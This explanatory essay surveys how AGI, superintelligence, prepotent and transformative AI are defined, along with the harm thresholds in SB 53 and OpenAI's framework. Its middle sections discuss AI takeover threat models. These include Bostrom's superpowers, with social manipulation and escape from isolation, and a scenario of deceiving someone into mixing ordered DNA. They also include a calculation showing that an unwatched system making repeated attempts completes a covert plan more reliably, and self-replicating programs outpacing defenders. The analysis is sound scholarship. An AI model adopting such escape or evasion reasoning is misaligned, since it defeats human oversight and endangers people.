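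4. They work out the *coverage*, the share of families in which the system is superhuman. For superintelligence it must be at least 0.95.

The same condition also requires a superhuman margin in every family, which implies a coverage of 1. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 0.95 as a reminder. With 100 families, a coverage of 0.95 would allow five failures, while the stricter condition allows none. With five families, the two conditions agree because one failure lowers coverage to 0.8, so C would fail either way. B could pass on breadth, but the scale has further requirements for superintelligence, including continued self-improvement and low cost.

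A system can have a superhuman margin even if its lead over the experts is small. Suppose it beats them by an average of 0.01 on the quality scale, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.1 / √25 = 0.02 and the margin is 0.5, so the system fails. With 400 tasks and the same lead, the standard error is 0.005 and the margin is 2, so it passes. The test measures how confident people can be that the system is better, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a system that "greatly exceeds" humans. To require a large lead, a definition would also have to set a minimum difference.

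Chojecki calculates a system's overall score as a weighted geometric mean of ten measures, including planning, memory and economic output, so a zero on any one of them makes the overall score zero. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter about weaknesses. It takes the system's lowest result within each family of abilities, and every family must pass its own threshold before the system reaches a level. A system that did very well on nine reasoning tests and very badly on a tenth would get the tenth result as its reasoning score.

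### Uneven abilities

These rules matter more because AI systems seem to improve at different rates in different domains, as evidence from 2026 suggests. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. AI systems also translated a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Several of these claims come from the companies that built the systems. The DeepMind report nevertheless describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match the median human on most cognitive tasks.

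Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, described a similar imbalance in January 2026. She wrote that AI agents were already surpassing human experts at one-shot tasks but still lagged at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She thought this explained their lower success rates on long, open-ended projects. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet manage a profitable vending machine. That example may soon be out of date for newer models, but METR's later finding that models designed no useful evaluations is similar evidence.

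Genewein and colleagues expect the first system at the level of the median human to already be superhuman at many tasks. By the time an uneven system's weakest ability surpasses that of the best human team, its strongest abilities may have been far beyond people's for years. A rule based on the lowest score is therefore a good guard against exaggerated claims, but it would give a late warning.

The order in which abilities arrive matters too. Morris and colleagues warn that a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering but weak ethical reasoning may be dangerous. None of the rules in the table would identify such a system, because they treat the five domains as interchangeable.

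### Which domains count

There is no agreed list of what "virtually all domains" includes, and the definitions in use imply different lists. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may not have a well-defined economic value. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a system would need a body to pass them all. The sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also differ on how good a system must be. Marcus's definition requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another requires AI to be better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

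Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. This would exclude most of the tiny puzzles that dominate the Legg-Hutter score. But nobody knows what will interest people in the future, and a list made a century ago would have left out programming. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats the Levels of AGI grid as an earlier step, instead proposes a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities. It argues that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. An agreed set of abilities would help, but a lawyer's work draws on many of them at once, and good scores on each would not prove that a system could do that work.

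Even people who agree about what matters can get different results if they divide it into different domains. C is superhuman in four of its five domains, or 80 per cent. If the researchers split management into hiring, budgeting, scheduling, bargaining and handling emergencies, and C is weak at all five, it is superhuman in only four of nine domains, or 44 per cent. Splitting mathematics into sixteen branches would raise A's share from 20 to 80 per cent, because A would then be superhuman in sixteen of twenty domains.

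Morris and colleagues recommend a "living" benchmark with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks, since no one can list everything a general system might do. Someone has to run that procedure, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the Levels of AGI framework has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or its choice of benchmarks, and that these decisions remain linked to the institution that wrote it. A company could therefore revise the test that its own products have to pass.

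The phrase "virtually all domains" still has some use without a list of domains. System A fails on any sensible list because it is poor at nearly everything people do. A system that beat the best human teams at everything anyone thought to try would pass however people divided the tasks into domains. Whether a system like C passes depends on the list, because it has many strengths and a few serious weaknesses. Present systems are uneven in this way.

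### A milestone without a list

Some people had claimed in the weeks before Cotra wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed but did not find the dispute very interesting, because people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" in very different ways. She proposed a more concrete milestone, a *self-sufficient AI population*. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supplies, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

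Such a population needs the abilities its work requires. It would have to repair power lines and buildings, mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more power stations. It would also have to find substitutes when materials ran out and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Abilities the machines could do without, such as writing poetry, don't count. The lowest-score rule fits this case well, because a population that could do everything except replace its chips would eventually stop running.

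A population of machines could reach the milestone by doing each of these jobs adequately, perhaps less well at first than people do now. Cotra argues that continued growth would require new science and eventually take the machines far beyond the human frontier. Conversely, a system could outthink all of humanity and still not be self-sufficient, because it had no robots or because people ran the power stations.

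Morris and colleagues would leave such facts out of a definition because they want to measure what a system could do regardless of legal and social obstacles. Cotra thinks including these facts is an advantage. She expects the companies involved to automate their work quickly once AI can handle every part of its own production, with obstacles delaying adoption by a couple of years at most. The milestone therefore reveals an important disagreement between her and anyone who expects a much longer delay. Including them also brings her proposal closer to measuring influence than the definitions based on performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that for a general technology to change society broadly, it also has to improve over time, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

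It may be unclear whether Cotra's milestone has been reached, because she expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few humans still working are replaceable. She also warns that AI systems might take over the world while still relying on people for physical tasks, so people may not be in control even if the AI population is not yet self-sufficient. The milestone is most closely connected to human extinction, because machines that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would not survive either.

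She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. An automated summary of her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence gives a 5 per cent chance of AI that dominates top human experts and a 2.5 per cent chance of self-sufficient AI. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. This is a reason to expect software to progress faster, but a self-sufficient population also needs working mines, factories and power stations.

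## Narrow abilities that bring wide influence

A system can be good at very little and still affect nearly everyone, because people in every trade depend on the same electricity, money and computers. If a program that can only find security flaws finds one in an operating system used by hospitals, banks and ports, whoever learns of the flaw could interrupt surgery, wage payments and shipping in an afternoon. A program that writes passable poems, tax returns and lesson plans can do more, but it may never affect anyone outside the household that uses it. The influence of a skill depends on how many people rely on what it acts on, and on whether anyone can prevent its use.

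### Six superpowers

Test scores are a poor measure of how much influence an AI could have. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines establishing that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. Nobody would know from this what the AI could do. It might have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult but have special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks and says a system has the corresponding *cognitive superpower* if it sufficiently excels at one of them.

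| Superpower | Skills | What it would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | a more intelligent system, which can acquire other skills |
| Strategizing | planning, forecasting, setting priorities | distant goals, victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | modelling people, rhetoric | human helpers, release from an isolated computer, influence on states |
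| Hacking | finding and exploiting security flaws | stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | designing advanced technologies | weapons, surveillance, settlement of space |
| Economic productivity | intellectual work that people will pay for | money for influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom says a system has a superpower in intelligence amplification, technology research or economic productivity only if its capabilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of the world's civilisation combined. A company that did 30 per cent of the world's research would not have the research superpower, because everyone else would still be doing 70 per cent. Bostrom notes that at most one agent can therefore have a particular superpower at any time.

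His wording for the other three is looser. The system's skill must be high compared with that of its rivals, the people it wants to influence or the experts who defend computers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary and online discussion of the chapter for a reading group, applies the strict condition to all six. The difference matters because a hacker only has to beat the defences of the computer it attacks, and most of the world's security experts are busy elsewhere. If two rival systems could each break into any bank, neither would exceed the rest of civilisation combined at hacking, since the rest would include the other system. Either could still do enormous harm, so the strict condition is too high a bar for wide influence.

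It is also unclear whether a system could have one superpower and lack the others for long. Bostrom thinks building a machine with any of the six appears to be as hard as building one with human-level general intelligence. He allows for exceptions, such as an engineering AI that simulates molecules and turns a user's rough description into a revolutionary design. But he adds that such an AI might have to interpret the request, predict how the design would behave outside the simulation and obtain the materials, all of which call for abilities outside engineering. If so, narrow systems will rarely have a true superpower, though some, like the program that finds security flaws, can be dangerous without one.

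### How one skill leads to others

Intelligence amplification leads to the other superpowers most directly, since a system that can improve its own mind can give itself whatever skills it lacks. A system that is good at strategy could gain those skills indirectly, by arranging for human programmers to choose it as the system they improve. Participants in *Superintelligence 8* also suggested that a skilled manipulator could recruit AI researchers, a hacker could steal the money to pay them, and an inventor with basic commercial sense could earn it.

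Bostrom describes a scenario by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a system uses one superhuman skill and otherwise ordinary ones. The system designs proteins that assemble themselves into a primitive machine, orders the DNA for them by email, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the vials that arrive. The machine then builds better ones. Bostrom remarks that only the design work requires more than human intelligence, because people talk gullible strangers into following instructions every day.

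The design work may be much harder than it sounds in this summary. AlphaFold has succeeded at predicting protein structures, but nobody has used it to build a self-assembling factory. Knowing how a given protein folds is only part of designing a set of proteins that work together as a machine.

Turning one skill into another also takes several steps, and people may notice at any of them. Suppose a plan has four steps and each attempt at a step has an 80 per cent chance of success. If one failure exposes the system and ends the plan, the chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If nobody is watching and an equally skilled system can make five independent attempts at each step, its chance of completing each one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent, and its chance of completing the plan is about 99.9 per cent.

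### The wise-singleton threshold

A set of capabilities exceeds Bostrom's *wise-singleton sustainability threshold* if a wise singleton that had them, and faced no intelligent opposition or competition, could eventually settle and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe. A *singleton* is a political structure that is well coordinated internally and has no external opponents. It is *wise* if it is patient and understands the risks that could destroy it.

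Bostrom argues that this standard is quite low, although it sounds extremely high. Present-day humanity, if united and wise, would exceed it with no new technology. It could postpone dangerous inventions, spend centuries improving its education and decision-making, and then proceed carefully, because natural disasters are unlikely to wipe it out in the meantime. He even suggests that humans with stone axes and fire may have passed the threshold twenty thousand years ago, although he admits this is an odd thing to say of people who had no chance of forming a singleton.

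The threshold leaves out opponents because Bostrom wants to separate two kinds of power. Without competitors, a system's exact level of ability hardly matters once it passes a certain minimum, since it has time to develop whatever it lacks. When others have conflicting goals, the outcome depends on how its abilities compare with theirs. The people with stone axes might have reached the stars eventually if left alone, but they would have lost to a neighbouring tribe with rifles. Exceeding the threshold is therefore no evidence that a system could take anything from humanity. The threshold does show that an AI would need only modest abilities to gain very wide influence once its opponents were gone.

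In a review of the book *Superintelligence*, quoted in [8], the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes Bostrom's argument that people owe their dominant position to their brains. He says a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but have not taken over the mice's world.

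Another participant doubted that general intelligence made humans powerful. Humans may instead have become powerful because they got better at storing information and passing it on. If so, a fairly narrow advantage gave humanity very wide influence, though it took many thousands of years. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people needed some intelligence to produce knowledge worth passing on. If the second is right, AI systems that share what they learn with millions of copies deserve close attention, even if no copy is especially clever.

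### Three abilities and an immune system

Critch and Krueger ask how little ability would be enough to make an AI system prepotent, meaning able to transform the Earth in a way that humanity could not stop. They suggest three kinds of capability, any one of which might be enough.

- *Technological autonomy* means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research and engineering. Such a system could build other prepotent systems or expand its own activities faster than people could respond, much as human industry has expanded at the expense of other animals.
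- *Replication speed* means copying itself and consuming the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene.
- *Social acumen* means manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

Technological autonomy is hardly a narrow ability, since it is close to Bostrom's research superpower and covers much of what an advanced economy does. Social acumen is narrower. As an example of it, Critch and Krueger point out that one man's speeches and writings, at a time of geopolitical unrest, did much to bring about the Holocaust. But the speeches would have done far less without a party, a police force and an army to act on them. A persuasive machine would also need institutions that did what it wanted, and studies so far have mostly measured the persuasion of individual people.

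Replication speed is the narrowest of the three abilities, and Critch and Krueger illustrate it with a virus. A virus takes apart a large organism's cells for materials to make more viruses, and may destroy the organism as a side effect. It only has to solve one specific problem, overwhelming or evading the immune system, and it is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense.

The outcome depends on two rates, as it would for a program that copies itself from computer to computer while defenders delete it. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and each makes 1.5 new ones, on average, before it is deleted. After ten generations there will be about 58,000. If the defenders work faster and each copy makes only 0.9 new ones, about 350 will be left. The length of a generation also matters. Suppose the defenders need a day to prepare a fix. In that time, one copy of a program that doubles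 every hour becomes about 17 million, whereas one copy of a program that doubles every day becomes two, although the programs might contain almost the same code.

The analogy works better for physical machines than for software. Software can spread only as far as there are computers to run it, and those computers need electricity and spare parts that people provide. Society also has defences that a body lacks. A company can disconnect its network for a day, and engineers can design a defence against a type of attack they have never seen before.

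*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, considers computer viruses that contain narrow AI. Such a virus might read someone's email and write a message that looks like part of an existing conversation, such as a note with a new version of an article attached. It would not have to understand the article. Turchin and Denkenberger think a virus affecting only one area, such as home robots or cars, would not cause human extinction. Many viruses at once, or one that worked on almost every computer, might cause a global catastrophe if someone had designed it to do as much damage as possible. If these viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could turn off the most vulnerable machines, but a surprise attack would leave no time for either.

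### Narrow systems in the hands of a state

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, begins his argument with AI systems that are "relevantly powerful and agentic", meaning roughly that they pursue goals and have the kind of power that matters for the risk. A system could fit this description and still have serious weaknesses. He treats it as a separate premise that some systems' pursuit of power would grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity, so a system's power-seeking could have serious effects without going that far.

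A narrow system can bring wide influence without goals of its own if a government uses it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe two ways narrow AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. It could speed up work on another technology, such as biological weapons, or it could strengthen the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which already has soldiers, spies and money. They expect this lead to be smaller than the one a superintelligence would have, so the owner might have to fight a war to use it.

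The essay *Narrow AI Nanny* develops the second route. Its historical example is the bombe, the electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed during the Second World War to test possible settings of the German Enigma cipher machine. The bombe could do nothing else, but it helped the Allies read enemy messages, and they had the fleets and armies to act on what they learned. The essay imagines modern equivalents that find all of an enemy's hidden missiles, or plan a nuclear war the way a program plays Go. It concedes that planning a war this way would need a perfect model of the real world, which is unlikely without general AI.

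The essay cites the AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala for the general condition that some offensive ability of the system must exceed humanity's ability to defend against it, as in the earlier example of the virus and the immune system. But according to the essay, one narrow system is unlikely to be enough, so a state would probably have to combine several, and only the United States and China had the resources and determination to do this when it was written. The essay also estimates that the advantage would last no more than a year. It gives no calculation for that figure, so the estimate is best read as a guess that competitors would catch up quickly.

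The state would also need to know that it was ahead. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, and nobody could be sure how far Soviet work had got. A government that overestimated its lead in AI might start a world war and lose it. The essay therefore favours systems that gather information, because they would also reveal what rivals can do.

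In all these cases the narrow system multiplies power that its owner already has. Image recognition lets a country with 200 spy satellites search the whole Earth every day, while a country with none has few pictures to search. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that applications such as image recognition would help militaries that are already wealthy. It compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a weapon. In a paper on international security, OpenAI notes that specialised models are already changing warfare but suggests that more general models may have the greatest potential. A general system could supply more of the planning and coordination that a narrow one has to get from its owner.

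### A program that only trades shares

Finance is an interesting test because money can buy so many other things. Imagine a program that trades shares better than anyone but can do nothing else. Suppose it starts with $10 billion and the total value of the world's listed shares stays at $100 trillion. If the program doubled its money every year, it would have $320 billion after five years and about $41 trillion after twelve.

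The program probably couldn't keep up that pace. With the total fixed, every dollar it gains is one that another investor loses, and after twelve years the others would have only $59 trillion left. Large orders also move prices against the buyer. But even at a much slower pace, the program could come to own a large part of the world's wealth.

Some participants in *Superintelligence 8* saw this as a serious danger. A fund with trillions of dollars would give its owners great power, and they could use the money to pay for research into more general AI. The program might also be hard to stop in time, because it would work inside an accepted institution such as a hedge fund. It could disrupt the economy just by continuing to collect assets, even if nobody used the money.

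Shares also carry votes, so whoever owns most of the voting shares in a lorry manufacturer can replace its directors and decide what it makes. The trading program would lack the skill to choose directors, so its owner would have to choose them. One participant argued that an AI in a hedge fund could make some billions of dollars by trading, but would have to buy and run companies to go further. Another found a program that ran a worldwide shipping business more worrying than one that traded shares, because the shipping program would be able to deal with the physical world. One reply was that the trading program could also gain wider power by using its money to hire people with the skills it lacked.

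The main objection was that governments would never let a single actor become so dominant. One participant said the world would permanently close the stock markets first, and anyone who still wanted to buy shares would have to go to the trading floor and sign a piece of paper. Exchanges and regulators have intervened on a small scale before, when they cancelled the most extreme trades on the evening of the Flash Crash.

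The objection is strong because a share is an entry in a register, and its value depends on companies honouring it and courts enforcing it. If governments agreed to, they could freeze the program's holdings, tax them away or cancel them, and the program would have no means of resisting.

But closing the markets would stop only new trades. The owner would keep the existing shares and votes unless governments took them, which would mean passing laws in many countries at once. Governments would also have to act early, but at 320 billion dollars the program would look like a very successful fund, and closing the markets would hurt pension savers and companies that needed to raise money. By the time the danger was obvious, the owner might have spent part of the fortune on land, newspapers and politicians' campaigns, and that spending would then matter much more than the program's trading skill.

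Suppose governments act anyway and ban electronic trading. The trading program becomes useless, just as Deep Blue would have been if someone had changed the rules of chess. It can't trade in person, and it can't work out what to do instead. A general system might have expected the ban and bought farms and factories beforehand, or hired a few hundred people to sign the paperwork. Governments could still defeat it, but they would have to keep changing the rules as it found new methods.

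New rules also defend better against some narrow abilities than others. People can change the rules of chess and share trading because people made them, but they cannot change the chemistry that lets a virus copy itself. Hacking is in between, because engineers can repair the flaw that a program used, but the repair does not recover what the program has already stolen.

A narrow system with a capable owner may survive a rule change that would stop it if it had no such owner. Turchin and Denkenberger note that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work for narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on people. Regulators concerned about the trading program would therefore do better to watch the hedge fund than the software, since the fund can replace or retrain the program or find another use for the money.

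Allied codebreaking against Enigma is a real example. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines. The existing bombes could not handle the change, and for about ten months the British could read almost none of that traffic. The codebreakers recovered with the help of codebooks that British sailors had taken from a sinking submarine, and engineers then built faster bombes for four rotors. *Narrow AI Nanny* is therefore not quite right to argue that the Allied codebreakers could tell they were ahead partly because the Axis powers did not adopt harder codes.

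## How large and how lasting the effect must be

If a program deletes one bank's records, the bank can usually restore them from backups within days. Making money worthless everywhere would do far more damage, and people might never undo it. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed thresholds for the effects of AI, ranging from about fifty casualties to control of the whole world. Some depend only on the size of the effect, while others also depend on whether people could stop it.

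### Harm thresholds in law and company rules

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets one of the lower thresholds. The law, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime.

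An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft with a threshold of 100, so the figure of 50 was a policy choice. The state's Labor Code, in FindLaw's version for January 2026, also uses 50 people and a billion dollars. From 2027, a state department must review each year which models and developers the law covers, but the definitions it must review do not include these two figures.

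OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used "catastrophic risk" for everything from that amount of economic damage to existential risks such as human extinction.

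| Rule | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as enacted | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2023 | severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |

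OpenAI also uses a version of California's figures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, refers to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of property damage, and says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

All these amounts are small compared with what humanity does every day. The world economy produces a billion dollars' worth of goods and services about every five minutes, and 300 billion in about a day. Road traffic kills more than three thousand people a day. Small groups of people have also exceeded California's threshold without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that did about ten billion dollars of damage by the US government's estimate. The hackers were dangerous, but nobody would call them more capable than humanity, because they only had to break into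 computers whose owners had not prepared for the attack.

A low threshold suits the law's purpose, which is to make companies look for danger early. Waiting until a system could outmatch all of humanity would be too late to regulate it. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

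### What the harm rules count

California and OpenAI both try to count only the risk that AI adds. California's SB 53 excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it is "net new", meaning nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021. Both approaches come close to measuring influence, because a model that repeats what is in a library book adds little to what its user could already do.

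Definitions differ in how they treat time. SB 53 counts the damage from a single incident, so a program that quietly cost each of 10,000 firms 200,000 dollars a year would do two billion dollars of damage a year and probably never meet its definition. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch observed that people usually use "safety" for harms at a particular place and time, like a car crash, whereas many ways of destroying the Earth would play out over years.

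To qualify under OpenAI's framework, a harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible measure could remedy it, so a slow harm can qualify only if it is irremediable. Withdrawing the model is one way to limit harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, suggests that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company offers a model only through its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light first and the company can then withdraw it. This is plausible for a wave of fraud, but withdrawing a model would not stop a virus that it had already helped someone make.

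OpenAI dropped persuasion from its 2025 framework because it decided that persuasion did not fit the criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this argument unconvincing and quotes the old threshold for the highest level of risk, a model able to convince "almost anyone" to act on certain beliefs. Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Whichever company is right about how to manage the risk, a system that could convince almost anyone would have enormous influence, so a list of dangers that omits persuasion is incomplete as a list of the ways a machine could surpass humanity.

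The names of the levels can also mislead. OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In 2025 the company had no Critical models, and its rules required it to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

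In November OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same "Critical" rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had begun releasing fixes. A company can therefore rate a model Critical and still believe it can sell it to selected customers with precautions. Such a model may be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, but the rating covers one domain and does not imply that people can no longer respond.

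### Transformative AI

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, used a far higher standard in 2016. It defined *transformative AI* as AI whose effects are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The standard depends on effects rather than intelligence, so many specialised programs could meet it together even if none of them could hold a conversation.

"Comparable" is a loose word, and the two revolutions were very different. Farming took thousands of years to spread and changed what most people ate, where they lived and how many of them there were. Industrialisation took about two centuries to change work and income on a similar scale. An AI boom might spread as fast as industrialisation but change life much less than farming did, so two economists could agree about everything the boom had changed and still disagree about whether it was transformative.

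Transformative AI can remain under human control. Steam engines changed the world even though people owned them and could shut them down. Critch and Krueger therefore treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI, made up of the systems that humanity could not stop after deployment.

### An impact as large as humanity's

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that humanity could not stop and that is at least as significant as humanity's own transformation of the Earth so far.

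They say that transformative AI roughly corresponds to the condition on impact. But their condition, read literally, is stricter. Humanity's transformation of the Earth includes both revolutions and everything else people have done, such as draining marshes and putting satellites in orbit, so matching one revolution would not be enough. The standard also rises as people do more, so a system that would have qualified in 1800 might not qualify today.

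The definition also doesn't give a unit. Humanity's impact can be measured in tonnes of concrete, species lost or degrees of warming, and a machine might exceed it on only one measure. The word "habitat" is also hard to apply to a system that took over every government but left the farms, forests and cities as they were. That system would have changed who controls Earth without visibly transforming it. Critch and Krueger would probably want to include it, since they worry about humanity losing control of the future, but the text fits a system that rebuilds the landscape much better.

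The definition is clearer about what can have the impact. It counts any collection of one or more automated decision-making units as an "AI system", whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. A thousand companies' programs could therefore be prepotent together, even if each company could switch off its own. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, by jbkjr, illustrates the danger with pollution. Nobody wants everyone else to pollute, but each person gains by driving to work, and most of the harm falls on others. Programs could harm everyone in the same way, even if each one does what its owner wants.

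### A change that nobody alive could stop

An impact counts as unstoppable if no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. The group may be as large as all of humanity. Future generations do not count, so an impact can qualify even if somebody might reverse it three centuries later.

Changing the nature of the impact does not count as stopping it. In 1973, lava from a volcano on the Icelandic island of Heimaey threatened to close the island's harbour, and people pumped seawater onto the lava to harden it and turn the flow aside. They saved the harbour but did not stop the eruption. Similarly, people might get a prepotent system to build on the seabed instead of on farmland. This could save billions of lives, but the system would still be remaking the planet, and people could no longer choose to keep the planet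 as it was.

Critch and Krueger want to separate the loss of that choice from the question of whether people survive. They call a prepotent system misaligned if it would bring about conditions in which humans could not survive. If steering the impact counted as stopping it, a system that people could guide towards a tolerable outcome would not be prepotent, and their classification would not cover the loss of choice. The distinction between steering and stopping becomes unclear when the steering is very successful. If people confined the machines to one desert, the machines would keep working, but their impact would be far smaller than humanity's, so people would in effect have stopped the transformation.

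A prepotent system need not be deadly, but Critch and Krueger think most would be unless people took great care. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation, while machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A large change to the Earth that lasted long enough would probably violate at least one human requirement. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable.

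The comparison probably overstates the danger from any system people would actually build. Unlike a planet, an AI system has designers, who need the same air and water as everyone else and would try to preserve them. Critch and Krueger partly accept this, since they say the odds depend on how much effort people put into safety. Their argument is strongest for changes the designers did not foresee.

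### Becoming prepotent after deployment

A system may be stoppable when people start using it and unstoppable later. Critch and Krueger count the moment when it becomes unstoppable as the deployment of a prepotent system, because the loss of control from then on may be much the same. They describe three stages, which must come in this order although some may coincide:

1. A deployed system becomes transformative. It will change the world greatly, but people may still be able to stop or reverse the change.
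2. It becomes prepotent. People can no longer stop or reverse the change, although they may be able to direct it.
3. It becomes misaligned in the sense of being unsurvivable. People can no longer prevent their own extinction.

The system might reach the second stage by improving itself or acquiring more machines, or without changing at all if people became weaker. Critch and Krueger list "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that make disaster more likely. The city in the first section had dismissed its traffic staff and removed the manual controls, but it could still cut the power. The traffic-light program therefore would not be prepotent even if it ran the lights in every city on Earth. It would come closer if machines also ran the power stations and nobody remembered how to disconnect them.

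A test before release is therefore incomplete. Even if testers find that people can stop a system today, they can't be certain that people could still stop it after relying on it for ten years.

### When one system builds another

Suppose that system A designs system B, and B makes the Earth uninhabitable. Critch and Krueger ask whether A "brought about" the result and leave the answer open. They note that anyone making a scientific claim that a system will not bring about such conditions must first settle this question.

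Counting only B would make it easy to declare dangerous systems safe, because A could design a hundred deadly successors and never qualify. Counting every contributor would include the programs that engineers used to design A's chips, and perhaps the first pocket calculator. One compromise would be to ask whether B, or something like it, would have existed without A. But if ten other companies were about to build B anyway, this test would clear A and every other system.

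California's SB 53 addresses a smaller version of the problem. It covers harm to which a model "materially" contributes, and excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. A court could apply that wording after an accident by looking at what each system did. It is harder to apply before release, when the other software does not yet exist.

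Another solution is to use the broad definition of an AI system, under which A and B can count as one collection that is prepotent whichever of them did the damage. This describes the disaster correctly but does not help a company deciding whether to release A. The safest course for the company is to treat whatever A could readily build as part of what A can do. Critch and Krueger's example of technological autonomy lends some support to this approach, since the danger in it lies partly in what the system could build.

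### Three cases

A chess program that nobody can beat fails both conditions, because winning at chess doesn't change the Earth and any player can stop playing.

The fossil-fuel economy is not an AI system, but its effects are large enough to make it a useful test. It has driven most of the industrial part of humanity's transformation of the Earth but did not cause the agricultural part, so it falls a little short of the literal standard. All of humanity could stop it by agreeing to burn no more coal, oil or gas. But these fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and stopping overnight would cut off heating, fertiliser and food deliveries and kill a great many people. The definition depends only on whether people are able to stop it, so the fossil-fuel economy counts as stoppable despite these consequences.

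Stopping the "impact" could mean stopping the cause or stopping all of its consequences. If people stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow, the sea would still rise for centuries as the ice and oceans responded to past warming. A definition needs to specify which meaning applies, especially for a system that does most of its damage before anyone switches it off.

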